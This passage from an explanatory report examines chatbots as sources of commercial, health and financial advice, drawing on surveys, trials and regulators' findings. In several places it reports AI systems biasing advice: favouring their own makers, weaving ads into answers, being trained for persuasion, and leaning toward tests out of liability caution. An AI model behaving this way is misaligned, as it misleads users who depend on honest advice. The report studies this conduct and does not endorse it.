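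These were simulations with made-up users, and most of the models are now old, so newer ones may behave better or worse. The researchers also did not find a company giving its chatbot such instructions. There is some evidence, however, that chatbots can favour their own makers. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) compared how favourably AI systems treat news stories about different AI companies, and found that some play down their own creators' controversies. Companies could have chosen this bias deliberately, or it could be an unintended effect of the training text.

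### Commissions and drug-company meals

Human advisors had the same conflict of interest long before chatbots did. DeJong and colleagues found in a 2016 study of Medicare prescriptions that American doctors who had accepted even one meal from a drug company were more likely to prescribe the drug it was promoting. Most of the meals cost less than $20. The study could not show that the meals caused the prescriptions, since companies may invite doctors who already like their drugs.

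Commissions can affect the advice people get about financial products. In *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (2017), Anagol, Cole and Sarkar sent people posing as customers to life insurance agents in India. The agents overwhelmingly recommended unsuitable policies that paid them high commissions. When the government made agents disclose their commission on one kind of policy, they switched to recommending other high-commission policies that had no disclosure rule.

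Disclosure can even make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisors who had seen it more closely. Some advisors earned more when the estimate was too high. They exaggerated more when the people they advised knew about this incentive, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. Those people allowed somewhat for the bias, but not enough. The "Sponsored" labels in the bookshop experiment had a similarly weak effect.

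Disclosure has been more useful to researchers and regulators than to patients and clients. The study of drug-company meals was possible because American law makes companies publish their payments to doctors. Britain went further and banned commissions on new retail investment advice from the end of 2012, so advisers have to charge their clients openly.

ChatGPT's current ads differ from a commission because the model writing the answer has no information about who has paid. If a company removed that separation, the conflict of interest could spread much faster than it does among human advisors. Insurance agents each decide how hard to push a bad policy, but one line in a chatbot's instructions could make it recommend that policy to millions of people the same day.

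### How far the need for trust protects users

A company that sells biased advice risks losing the trust that makes people ask it for advice. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that companies have to weigh quick advertising profits against keeping their users. Paying customers can switch to a rival in minutes. After the researchers explained the promotion to the book buyers, the share who kept the book instead of the dollar fell by about five percentage points in the groups the chatbot had tried to persuade, and by only about one point among those who had used the search page.

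Companies have also given up things that would probably have made them money. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update even though people in early tests had liked it, and it keeps ads out of conversations with lonely or grieving people, who might be easy to sell to. Anthropic has so far run no ads and has trained Claude to disagree with users more often, although users tend to prefer a chatbot that approves of them. It is hard to estimate how much revenue any of these decisions cost, because a reputation for honesty can also attract customers.

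A company's need to keep users' trust protects them only if they find out when its advice was bad. A traveller who overpays for a flight may see a cheaper fare the next day, but a woman who leaves a decent husband or a man who buys a mediocre pension may never learn that they were badly advised. Most of the book buyers noticed nothing until the researchers told them, and even then their trust fell only slightly. Competition may therefore do more to keep advice honest about flights and shoes than about the most important decisions.

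Competition can also push developers to train models for sales or engagement. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which trained models to win over simulated audiences, notes that developers have built guardrails against some harmful uses but face no comparable limits on this kind of training. Its simulated audiences may not behave like real ones. Ordinary quality tests might not detect the resulting change in a model's answers. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), instructing a model to work ads into its answers lowered its scores on some benchmarks by only about 2%.

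A company's fear of blame can also bias its chatbot's advice. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), an experiment with a health chatbot, found that it was very cautious about medicines but tended to encourage diagnostic tests. A developer may face a lawsuit if its chatbot recommends the wrong drug, whereas patients and the health system pay for an unnecessary scan. The researchers say only that the pattern is consistent with these incentives, and the chatbot could also have learned it from cautious medical writing.

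Senator Edward Markey questioned seven large AI companies about their advertising safeguards and introduced a bill to ban chatbot advertising to minors. OpenAI already does not show ads to accounts it believes belong to people under 18.

Outsiders could test some of the companies' promises without seeing inside their systems. ChatGPT's free plan comes with and without ads, so researchers could ask both versions the same questions about debt, insomnia or a failing marriage and compare the answers. If the version with ads recommended more purchases or kept people talking longer, that would be much stronger evidence of the ads' influence than reasoning about incentives.

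## Health advice and the place of the doctor

The effect of a chatbot's health advice depends partly on whether the person also sees a doctor, who can correct the chatbot's mistakes. Someone might ask a chatbot before an appointment to work out what to say, ask afterwards to make sense of a diagnosis, or ask and then not see a doctor at all.

### Before, after or instead of a visit

Gallup and West Health, a nonprofit that works on ageing and the cost of care, surveyed 5,660 American adults from 27 October to 22 December 2025. A quarter had used AI for health information or advice, according to West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026). People who had done so in the past 30 days gave these reasons:

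| Reason | Share of recent users |
|---|---|
| Wanted answers quickly | 71% |
| Wanted additional information | 71% |
| Curious about what AI would say | 67% |
| Prefer to do research before seeing a doctor | 59% |
| Prefer to do research after seeing a doctor | 56% |
| Wanted help outside normal business hours | 42% |
| Didn't want to pay for a doctor's visit | 27% |
| Felt dismissed or ignored by a provider in the past | 21% |
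| Didn't have time to make an appointment | 21% |
| Too embarrassed to talk to a person | 18% |
| Couldn't access a doctor or provider | 16% |
| Unable to pay for a doctor's visit | 14% |

Most of these people used AI in addition to a doctor, and 84% of recent users still saw a health care provider. Among Americans who had used AI for health information, 46% said it made them more confident about talking to a provider or asking questions, 22% said it helped them identify problems earlier, and 19% said it helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures. Users judged for themselves which tests and procedures were unnecessary, and some users may have been wrong.

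A smaller group, 14% of recent users, told Gallup that in the past 30 days AI advice had led them not to see a provider they would otherwise have seen. West Health projects this to 14 million adults, but it also estimates that 66 million Americans have used AI for health, and 14% of that is only about 9 million. The higher projection may be based on a broader count of users, since West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* gives a sample of 2,407 for this question, or 43% of everyone surveyed.

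Skipping a visit can be reasonable, because many colds and sore knees get better without a doctor. The survey doesn't show how many of the people who stayed at home needed care. Raynes and Maese report in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* that 11% of recent users had received advice from AI that they believed was unsafe, and that only 4% strongly trusted its accuracy.

In a KFF poll of 1,343 adults in February and March 2026, 58% of those who had used AI for advice about their physical health in the past year later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Among those who had used it for mental health advice, 42% followed up with a mental health professional, though this figure comes from 234 people and could be off by eight percentage points.

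By KFF's figures, about 12% of all American adults, and 21% of those under 30, asked AI about their physical health and then did not follow up with a doctor. These numbers are higher than Gallup's partly because KFF did not ask whether people would have gone to the doctor without AI. Someone who asked how to stretch a stiff back, for example, may never have considered making an appointment.

### The Oxford trial

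*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which University of Oxford researchers tested whether chatbots help people work out what is wrong and what to do about it. The 1,298 participants were selected to match the demographics of UK adults. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. Each participant had to name the likely condition and choose the next step, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital.

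The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use. Most of the control group turned to a search engine. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, Gulf Today (2026) and The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* report the results:

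| Who assessed the scenario | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | over 56% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People using search or other sources | over 40% | at least as often as people using a model |

The models could usually identify the condition from a complete description, but people who used them identified it about a third of the time. Bean and colleagues found three problems in the conversations:

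- **What people typed:** Users often didn't know which details the model needed, and tended to give them a few at a time.
- **How the models responded to wording:** Slight differences in a question produced very different answers. Two participants described the same kind of brain bleed to GPT-4o. One wrote of "the worst headache ever", which had come on suddenly, and the model correctly told them to seek help immediately. The other wrote of a "terrible headache", and the model suggested a migraine and rest in a dark room.
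- **What people took from the answers:** The models often mixed good and bad suggestions, and users struggled to tell them apart. Some ignored a correct diagnosis.

The gap between the models and their users is much wider for naming the condition than for choosing what to do. Choosing what to do matters more to most patients, who need to know whether to go to hospital tonight and can leave the diagnosis to the staff there. The chatbots did not improve these decisions compared with search, but the trial did not show that they made them worse. Even when given the whole scenario, the models alone chose the right step only a little more than half the time.

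Participants were also acting out someone else's illness from a written scenario. They may not have been able to answer a follow-up question about where it hurts, as a real patient could. But a real patient may be frightened or confused, and has no written description of the symptoms to work from.

### Tests of newer chatbots

The models in the Oxford trial date from 2024, and no one appears to have repeated the trial with the chatbots of 2026. Several studies have tested newer models on written cases, without real users. They mostly measure triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care.

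Studies of how well chatbots judge medical urgency have produced very different results. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbot triage, cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health rated 51.6% of clear emergencies as less urgent than they were, and 64.8% of cases suitable for home care as more urgent. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), by contrast, the chatbots underrated about 6% of psychiatric emergencies. The two studies used different cases and models, so neither study's rates apply to chatbots in general.

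The accuracy of a chatbot's advice also depends heavily on how much information it is given. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested six recent models on 60 published cases, and their answers fell within the accepted range 81.8% of the time. When the researchers phrased the cases more naturally, GPT-5.3 Instant got 82.5% right if the case included objective data, but only 65.8% if it listed symptoms alone, which are usually all a worried person at home can report. Across all six models, 103 answers underrated the urgency when only symptoms were available, compared with 34 when the models had more information.

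This resembles the problem the Oxford researchers found, and chatbots could reduce it by asking better questions. *CARE-Bench* suggests that the best reply to a vague complaint may be to ask for the missing detail and give a brief safety warning. A long answer that combines self-care advice, emergency signs and several questions can leave someone who feels dizzy unsure what to do next.

A Google study offers some evidence that a more structured conversation helps. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) analysed conversations from 802 American adults who wanted to prepare for a medical appointment. Some used a chatbot based on Gemini 2.5 Flash that had been given minimal instructions. Others used the same model with instructions to gather background first, explain what to expect, suggest questions for the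 doctor and write a summary.

In a survey afterwards, 73.8% of respondents who had used the structured chatbot felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0% of those who had used the plain one. More of them were also confident that they knew what to ask (81.4% against 67.1%). Doctors who did not know the study's design reviewed a sample of completed conversations and judged 67.2% of the structured ones comprehensive, compared with 50.6% of the plain ones. They rated both kinds highly for safety, with no significant difference.

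Tan and colleagues had no group that prepared without AI, so the study can't show whether either chatbot was better than a handwritten list of questions. Only 59 people reported on an actual appointment, too few to detect whether it went better. Patients' ratings did not correlate significantly with doctors' ratings of the same conversations, so a high satisfaction score is poor evidence that medical advice is sound.

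### Patients who arrive with a chatbot's opinion

In June 2025, a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, took part in an experiment on patients' use of a medical chatbot before seeing a doctor. *Directional AI Advice* analyses 11,666 visits from the experiment. The researchers randomly offered access before half the visits, and patients used the chatbot before 17% of those visits. The chatbot often brought up treatment unprompted. Patients mentioned ordinary medicines in 11% of their messages, but the chatbot did so in 59% of its replies.

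The chatbot was cautious about recommending medicines but readily suggested tests, and its advice affected what doctors did. Offering access reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from about 23%. Only 17% of patients used the chatbot, so the effect on those who did must have been much larger. Dividing 4.6 by 17% gives a reduction in prescriptions of about 27 points. Total spending did not detectably change.

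Chatbots from competing companies can share this bias, so it could also affect patients who use other models. The researchers gave the patients' opening messages to six widely used models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and every one recommended tests without reservation far more often than medicines. The researchers did not test whether these models also changed patients' treatment. In Sichuan, the shift away from medicines may not have been harmful, since Chinese hospitals have long overprescribed antibiotics, and patients with access to the chatbot were no more likely to return within two weeks. But some patients may have missed a medicine they needed or had an unnecessary test.

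Doctors still had a lot of influence. The changes were concentrated among doctors who told the researchers they welcomed what patients had learned elsewhere, and were largely absent among those who stressed their own authority. Doctors also didn't change how they treated patients without access to the chatbot. Three to six months later, prescribing no longer differed between the two groups of patients, but those who had been offered the chatbot were still slightly more likely to have a test.

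Among patients offered the chatbot, 83.3% were very satisfied with the visit, compared with about 86% of other patients, and 84.5% intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with 90%. Doctors who saw some of these patients were more likely than other doctors to report that patients described their symptoms very clearly (24.8% against 19.4%), but they also thought patients were less likely to follow medical advice.

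These differences are uncertain because only 13% of patients and only 171 doctors answered the survey. Hospital records show no detectable change in whether patients kept their appointments, bought the medicines or completed the tests. The chatbot may have made patients more willing to question their doctors without making them less likely to follow their advice. Questioning a doctor can also be useful, particularly where unnecessary prescriptions are common.

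People may also trust doctors less when doctors use chatbots. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* cites experiments in which people who read that a physician used AI to help with diagnosis trusted the physician less and were less inclined to seek care. People also said they were less likely to follow advice from a chatbot than from a physician. Both findings concern intentions, and many people in the British trial of personal advice later said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

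### Empathy and time

Chatbots often write more sympathetic replies than doctors. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2026) combined nine studies that compared GPT-4 with clinicians and found that GPT-4 scored higher for empathy by 1.03 standard deviations, a large difference. The difference ranged from 0.23 for questions about lupus to 2.08 for replies to patients' complaints.

Part of the explanation may be time. A chatbot can produce three considerate paragraphs in seconds, while a doctor answering messages between appointments may manage two sentences. Reading a kind reply is also different from having a doctor notice that a patient has gone quiet, or ring the next day with the results. But one in five recent AI users in the Gallup survey had felt dismissed or ignored by a provider, and for them a chatbot's considerate replies may be an improvement. The Sichuan study,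 in which the average visit lasted about nine minutes, suggests that patients who have had a full explanation from a chatbot may expect more from the doctor and leave disappointed.

Chatbots could lighten doctors' workload by helping patients describe their symptoms clearly, or add to it by convincing patients of a wrong diagnosis that the doctor then has to correct. *Directional AI Advice* cites a trial by Tao and colleagues (2026) in which a hospital's chatbot took patients' histories, suggested diagnoses and ordered tests before the patients saw a specialist, and consultations became shorter. But a general-purpose chatbot that sends people with minor complaints to the doctor, as ChatGPT Health did in nearly two thirds of the test cases, would lead to more visits.

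### Who gains access

Cost matters much more to poor users than to rich ones. In the Gallup survey, 32% of recent users with household incomes below $24,000 had turned to AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those with incomes of $180,000 or more. KFF found that 38% of users under 30 gave the lack of a regular provider or an appointment as a major reason for using AI, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. Among uninsured adults, 30% had asked AI about their mental health, compared with 14% of insured adults.

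But free access doesn't guarantee that the people who need help most will benefit. Pew found that higher-income Americans use chatbots for health more than poorer ones do, and in Sichuan, younger, male and employed patients were most likely to take up the offer. Because the doctors there treated everyone else as before, any benefit from the chatbot went only to those who used it. In the United States, uninsured people may have only a chatbot to consult, while well-insured patients can use one to get more out of seeing a specialist.

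### Utah's supervised pilots

Utah is testing a more controlled way to use AI in medicine. On 6 January 2026, the state agreed to let software from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. A licensed provider must already have prescribed the drug. The software may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or handle controlled substances.

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out duties that don't apply when someone asks an ordinary chatbot about blood pressure pills. Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with AI and how to complain to the state. It must also send monthly reports and disclose any harm it learns of. It may not sell patients' data or use it for advertising, even with names removed, and patients keep their right to seek legal remedies.

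Human supervision is supposed to loosen in three phases. At first a doctor authorises every renewal, then doctors check 10% of cases, and finally they check a random sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports on the first five months, all of them in the first phase. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The software referred the other 28% of cases to a doctor, and doctors considered about a third of those referrals overly cautious.

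These judgments are weak evidence of safety because Doctronic's own doctors made them on a small sample. The state has begun an independent review. About three months into the pilot, officials had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits either, according to a status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found ways someone might deliberately manipulate the system.

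In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The board argued that doctors also use prescription renewals to adjust doses and look for side effects, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Officials replied that a doctor was still reviewing every recommendation, and they later set up a joint working group with the board.

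TechTarget also quotes the health law scholar Michelle Mello, who warned of "scope creep", in which a company expands a system after approval without the same scrutiny. Utah has since widened its programme, though with new companies and separate approvals. In October it added three pilots covering acne treatments, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The acne software, from Nolla Health, can issue a patient's first prescription, which Doctronic's cannot. It starts at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. Physicians review the software's prescriptions in three stages.

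Utah's approach works because the tasks are narrow enough to check. A doctor can judge whether a prescription renewal was right. But nobody could review everything people ask ChatGPT about their health, and many of those questions don't lead to a recorded decision.

### Bad advice compared with no advice

A chatbot that wrongly tells someone to wait could do serious harm if he could otherwise see a doctor tomorrow. The same answer may change nothing for someone who can't afford a doctor, because he was going to wait anyway. But people usually have some other source of advice. Most can use a search engine, and in the Oxford trial people who did so made decisions at least as good as those of people who used the 2024 models.

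Suppose that 1,000 people without a doctor are worried about a symptom, that 20 of them have an emergency, and that eight of those 20 would stay at home without a chatbot's advice. If everyone follows a chatbot that misses half of emergencies, ten stay at home, two more than without it. If the chatbot misses only 6%, about one stays at home, and seven more people get urgent care. The triage studies found error rates close to both of these, so they don't show whether a chatbot would help or harm this group.

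False alarms matter too. If the other 980 people need only care at home and the chatbot exaggerates the urgency for 65% of them, it will tell about 640 people that they need more care than they do. Insured patients might lose an afternoon to an unnecessary appointment, while uninsured patients have to choose between paying for one and spending the night worrying.

Researchers have measured chatbots' wrong answers far more often than harm to patients. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes a study in which evaluators judged only 31% of ChatGPT's 94 answers to incomplete questions correct, but notes that the study did not measure misdiagnosis or delayed treatment. The Sichuan experiment used hospital records and found no sign of worse health in the short run. But its patients had all booked an appointment, and Google's study recruited people preparing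 for one, so neither study covers people who ask a chatbot because they have no doctor to see.

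## Money advice outside the regulated system

Almost anyone in Britain can see a doctor for free, but most people have no financial adviser. The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises British financial firms, surveyed 17,950 adults in the first half of 2024 for its *Financial Lives 2024 survey* (2025). Only 8.6% had received regulated advice on investments, pensions or retirement in the previous year. Regulated advice comes from a licensed and supervised person or firm that is legally answerable to the client.

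### Why regulated advice is out of reach

The FCA estimates that another 29% of adults, or 15.8 million people, had no regulated advice but may have needed support. They had at least £10,000 in savings and investments, or a pension pot of at least £10,000 that they expected to need within two years. This group is often called the advice gap, though estimates of its size depend on the definition. The research firm Boring Money estimates it at 14.6 million people in 2026, up from 12 million a year earlier, according to IFA Magazine's *UK Advice Gap grows to 14.6 million* (2026).

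In the FCA survey, 60% of these people said they didn't need an adviser, 16% had trouble finding or choosing one, and 14% mentioned fees. But demand depends on the price. When asked to imagine investing an inheritance of £100,000, 36% said they would consider paying £1,500 for one-off advice, while 76% would consider free guidance. The FCA's definition leaves out people with less than £10,000, who are more likely to need help with debts than with investments.

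Small clients are unprofitable for advisers. A 2025 FCA survey of advice firms found that a typical client has £250,000 in assets and pays £2,000 a year, or 0.8% of those assets. The same fee would take 10% of £20,000 in savings every year. There are also too few advisers. Britain has about 31,000, each with around 150 clients, so advising all 15.8 million people in the advice gap would require more than 100,000 extra advisers.

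The share of financial advisers willing to take on clients with less than £50,000 to invest fell from 52% in 2019 to 26% in 2024, as Thomas reports in *Is financial advice just for the rich?*, an article for the consumer organisation Which?. In 2022, 89% of UK adults had less than £50,000 to invest. The average minimum that advisers require has since reached £168,000, according to Financial Planning Today (2026), which cites a survey of nearly 700 advice professionals by the software company Dynamic Planner.

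Rules that protect clients have contributed to this. Thomas points out that Britain's ban on commissions left advisers dependent on fees, which made people with little to invest less attractive as clients. In 2023, the FCA introduced the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to show that they give customers fair value. According to Royal London's *The 2025 Advice Gap Report by the lang cat* (2025), half of the advisers who answered a survey by the consultancy the lang cat had stopped serving some clients because of the duty.

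Free human help is available. The government-backed MoneyHelper service answers questions about any money topic, Pension Wise offers appointments to people over 50 with certain pensions, and charities such as StepChange help people in debt. New FCA rules let high-street banks offer free guidance on pensions and investments from April 2026, according to City AM's *Brits increasingly turning to ChatGPT for investment advice*. But guidance services generally explain the options without telling people which to choose.

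Someone with £15,000 in a savings account can ask ChatGPT whether to move it into shares and get a free recommendation in seconds. The answer may name a product. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026), a study of American savers' questions, found that GPT-5.2 suggested high-yield savings accounts in 59% of its answers and products from the fund company Vanguard in 7%.

### What young investors think protects them

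On 24 July 2026, the FCA surveyed 666 UK adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some within a year. According to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, 56% trusted AI tools, compared with 47% for television and radio, 46% for the press and 29% for social media influencers.

Many of them overestimated their protection if the advice turned out to be bad. General-purpose chatbots fall outside the FCA's regulation, but 44% believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated, and 32% wrongly expected compensation from the official schemes that cover customers of regulated firms. Although 73% knew that AI can give inaccurate information, 38% thought it was fine to base an investment decision solely on an AI tool's output.

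These figures describe young people interested in investing, not the public. The sample is small enough that chance could move each percentage by about four points, and the FCA ran the survey on a single day through a commercial survey platform. A larger survey found less trust in AI. In April 2026, the polling company Yonder asked 5,026 UK adults with bank accounts about AI and money. Only 26% considered tools like ChatGPT a reliable source of financial information or advice, according to the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*. The figure was 37% among people aged 25 to 34, the most trusting group. The two surveys asked different questions, but people interested in investing probably also trust AI more.

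The larger survey confirms the confusion about protection. Only 40% of adults knew that they would have no formal route to redress after taking investment advice from a general-purpose chatbot. Most of the rest said they didn't know, and 21% picked at least one route that does not exist. That share was 41% among people who already used AI for their finances, the group most exposed to bad advice.

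*Consumer use and understanding of Generative AI* (2024), an earlier study for a group of British regulators called the DRCF, suggests why. In interviews with 45 people, participants assumed that AI tools for money were regulated because they knew that finance is heavily regulated.

Among people in the April survey who had used AI while choosing a financial product, between 62% and 80%, depending on the product, said they compared its advice with other information. Between 14% and 25% said they followed its suggestion, far below the 75.6% who reported following a chatbot's advice in the British trial. However, survey respondents could give several answers, and someone who checked a suggestion and then followed it may have mentioned only the checking.

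### The Which? tests

In September 2025, researchers at Which? asked six AI tools 40 questions about money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel. Experts marked each answer for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which included advising people to seek professional help when needed. Which?'s *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice* reports the combined scores. In 2026, Which? used similar criteria to test the free versions of five of these tools on 15 personal finance questions.

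| Tool | 2025 score, 40 consumer questions | 2026 score, 15 money questions |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71% | 60% |
| Google AI Overviews | 70% | 63% |
| Gemini | 69% | 68% |
| Copilot | 68% | 66% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 60% |
| Meta AI | 55% | not tested |

The score combines accuracy with qualities such as clarity, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of the answers were correct. On accuracy alone, the 2026 scores ranged from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini.

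In one of the 2025 questions, the researchers deliberately overstated a tax limit, asking how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance" when people could put at most £20,000 a year into these tax-free accounts. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax rules. When asked about claiming a tax refund, ChatGPT and Perplexity listed companies that charge high fees alongside the free government service.

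In the 2026 test, ChatGPT invented a savings product, and Copilot and Google's summaries gave capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024. ChatGPT sent people with lost pensions to an advice service that no longer exists. The tools tended to answer as if the user were American unless the researchers said they were in Britain.

The tools did better on questions with stable answers that are easy to find online, such as how to pay off debt or how much the state pension is worth. When the researchers asked how much they could borrow for a mortgage, all five tools asked for at least the user's salary before giving a figure.

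All five tools scored lower in 2026, but they may not have got worse, because the second set of questions was different and entirely about money. Google objected that 15 questions were too few to be representative, and OpenAI said that ChatGPT gave different results with its search tool switched on. Some faults appeared in both tests, including citing Reddit threads as sources and linking to companies that make money from people who don't know of a better option. Which? would have to ask newer versions the same questions to find out whether they have improved. Neither test measured how often human advisers would make the same mistakes, so it would also help to ask them those questions.

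### Sound principles and unreliable details

Choukhmane and colleagues found that a chatbot's general advice on saving and investing was mostly sound. They asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances and write questions about spending and investing, and kept 952 of the responses. They simulated 1,000 people from the age of 22. In each year of a simulated life, GPT-5.2 answered a question from a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment, with the figures changed to match the simulated person's. A second model turned the answer into amounts to spend, save and invest.

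Following the advice would bring most people closer to what economic theory recommends. Virtually all the simulated savers had more than $10,000 saved by age 30, whereas many real respondents had little at any age. Almost all the simulated savers owned shares, mostly through diversified funds. On average they held around 65% of their wealth in shares, and this proportion fell after about age 45. The chatbot also raised points that people had not thought of, such as keeping money within easy reach, which 84% of its answers mentioned but only 6% of respondents did.

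The advice was also cruder, relying on round numbers and rules of thumb. It called for sharp spending cuts after a job loss, even for people with enough savings, and for too little spending in retirement. It recommended fewer shares to women than to men. About two thirds of that gap came from differences in what men and women wrote, and the other third appeared when the researchers added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to identical questions.

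These results are compatible with the Which? tests. "Build up an emergency fund and buy a cheap, diversified fund" has been good advice for decades, while tax rates and allowances change from year to year and differ between countries. The American study mostly measured the first kind of advice, and it did so in the United States, where chatbots tend to assume their users live. It also assumed that everyone followed the chatbot's advice, so it doesn't show that real users end up better off.

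Human sources of advice have faults too. Professional advisers can be expensive and have conflicts of interest, and Choukhmane and colleagues cite research showing that popular finance books often contain fallacies. For a saver who can't afford an adviser, following a chatbot's broad recommendations is probably better than leaving everything in a current account.

### When many savers make the same mistake

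As in the example of 1,000 people with the same pension decision, generally good advice can still do harm if everyone shares its errors. How much depends on how closely the errors are related. Suppose each of n savers puts too much or too little into shares. Let σ (sigma) be the standard deviation of their errors, which is roughly the size of a typical error, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between any two savers' errors. If ρ is 0, one saver's error reveals nothing about another's, and if it is 1, everyone makes the same error. The variance of the average error, which is its standard deviation squared, is then:

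variance of the average error = σ² × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) ÷ n

The formula comes from adding up the savers' errors. Each of the n savers contributes σ² to the variance of the total, and each of the n × (n − 1) ordered pairs contributes ρ × σ². The average is the total divided by n, so its variance is the variance of the total divided by n².

Suppose one million savers decide how much of their savings to hold in shares, and their errors have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A saver who should hold 60% in shares might typically hold 50% or 70%.

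| Correlation (ρ) | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 points |
| 0.01 | 1 point |
| 0.25 | 5 points |
| 1 | 10 points |

When the errors are independent, people who hold too much in shares almost exactly offset people who hold too little. With a correlation of 0.25, the average is off by about 5 points, and adding more savers barely reduces the error. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be very hard to notice among a few hundred people, makes the collective error a hundred times larger than it would be with no correlation.

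Each saver's typical error is 10 points in every row, so the correlation matters only for savers as a group. If the million savers have £20,000 each, a 5-point error across the group puts £1 billion too much or too little in shares. That is small for a stock market, but a similar error across tens of millions of pensions could leave a generation short of money in the same years. It could also move prices if everyone tried to correct it at once.

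When savers follow a chatbot's advice only partly, their shared error shrinks but doesn't disappear. Suppose savers start with independent errors of typically 10 points and consult one chatbot, whose error is also typically 10 points but is the same for everyone. Each saver moves 40% of the way towards its recommendation, about as far as people moved towards AI advice in the forecasting experiment. Each saver's typical error falls from 10 points to about 7, because combining two independent opinions is usually more accurate than relying on one. But the savers' average is now off by about 4 points instead of 0.01.

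### How similar the recommendations are

Nobody knows ρ for people who take financial advice from chatbots, but researchers have estimated a related correlation for the models themselves. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) had seven language models respond as traders to 64 market scenarios. They set aside each model's reaction to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and compared what was left. Averaging over any number of such models could remove only about half of the variance, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.5.

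More capable models behaved more alike, and two models from the same company were not detectably more alike than two from different companies. If the same holds for advice, spreading users across ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude would add less variety to the advice than one might expect. But savers' decisions should be less correlated than the models' behavior, since savers ask different questions and only partly follow the answers.

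Other evidence on whether models give similar advice is mixed. In the pension experiment, two models with identical information gave materially different advice. Choukhmane and colleagues also cite a study in which language models' investment recommendations varied considerably by chance. But when they repeated their own simulation with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, the main results were much the same. These findings can both be true because random differences between answers cancel out across a million savers, while a tendency the models share remains.

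Similar advice is most dangerous when it leads many people to sell at once. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which language models gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. With accurate information, the models brought the price closer to the asset's true value. The researchers then gave every model the same false commentary, claiming that the estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were language models, the price strayed five to seven times further from the true value than with random traders alone.

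This was a simulated market with a single asset, and the models placed their own orders. A person who reads a chatbot's answer still has to decide what to do and log in to a broker, which slows any rush to sell. That delay could disappear if people let software trade for them. In the FCA's April survey, 20% of adults said they would probably or definitely use AI to manage some of their finances within limits they set.

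*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) models many ordinary investors relying on one underlying AI model. Using several AI providers did not reduce market-wide selling in the paper's model, but varying the automated rules did. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites an experiment with coordination games in which humans tended to make different choices when the rewards favoured variety, while language models kept making similar ones.

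Ordinary chatbot advice could increase or reduce selling during a crash. Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recommended fewer shares to people who mentioned economic uncertainty. If frightening news led millions of users to mention it in the same week, they might all be advised to hold less. But the model seldom told people to adjust their investments as the market moved, which would mean less trading.

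Financial authorities have warned about herding but have not measured it among chatbot users. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* lists reports from the Bank of England, the International Monetary Fund and two international regulatory bodies that identify correlated behaviour as a way AI could threaten financial stability. Mills (2026) warns in *The Mills Review*, a report commissioned by the FCA, that reliance on similar models and data could cause herding across financial services.

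### The mistakes savers already share

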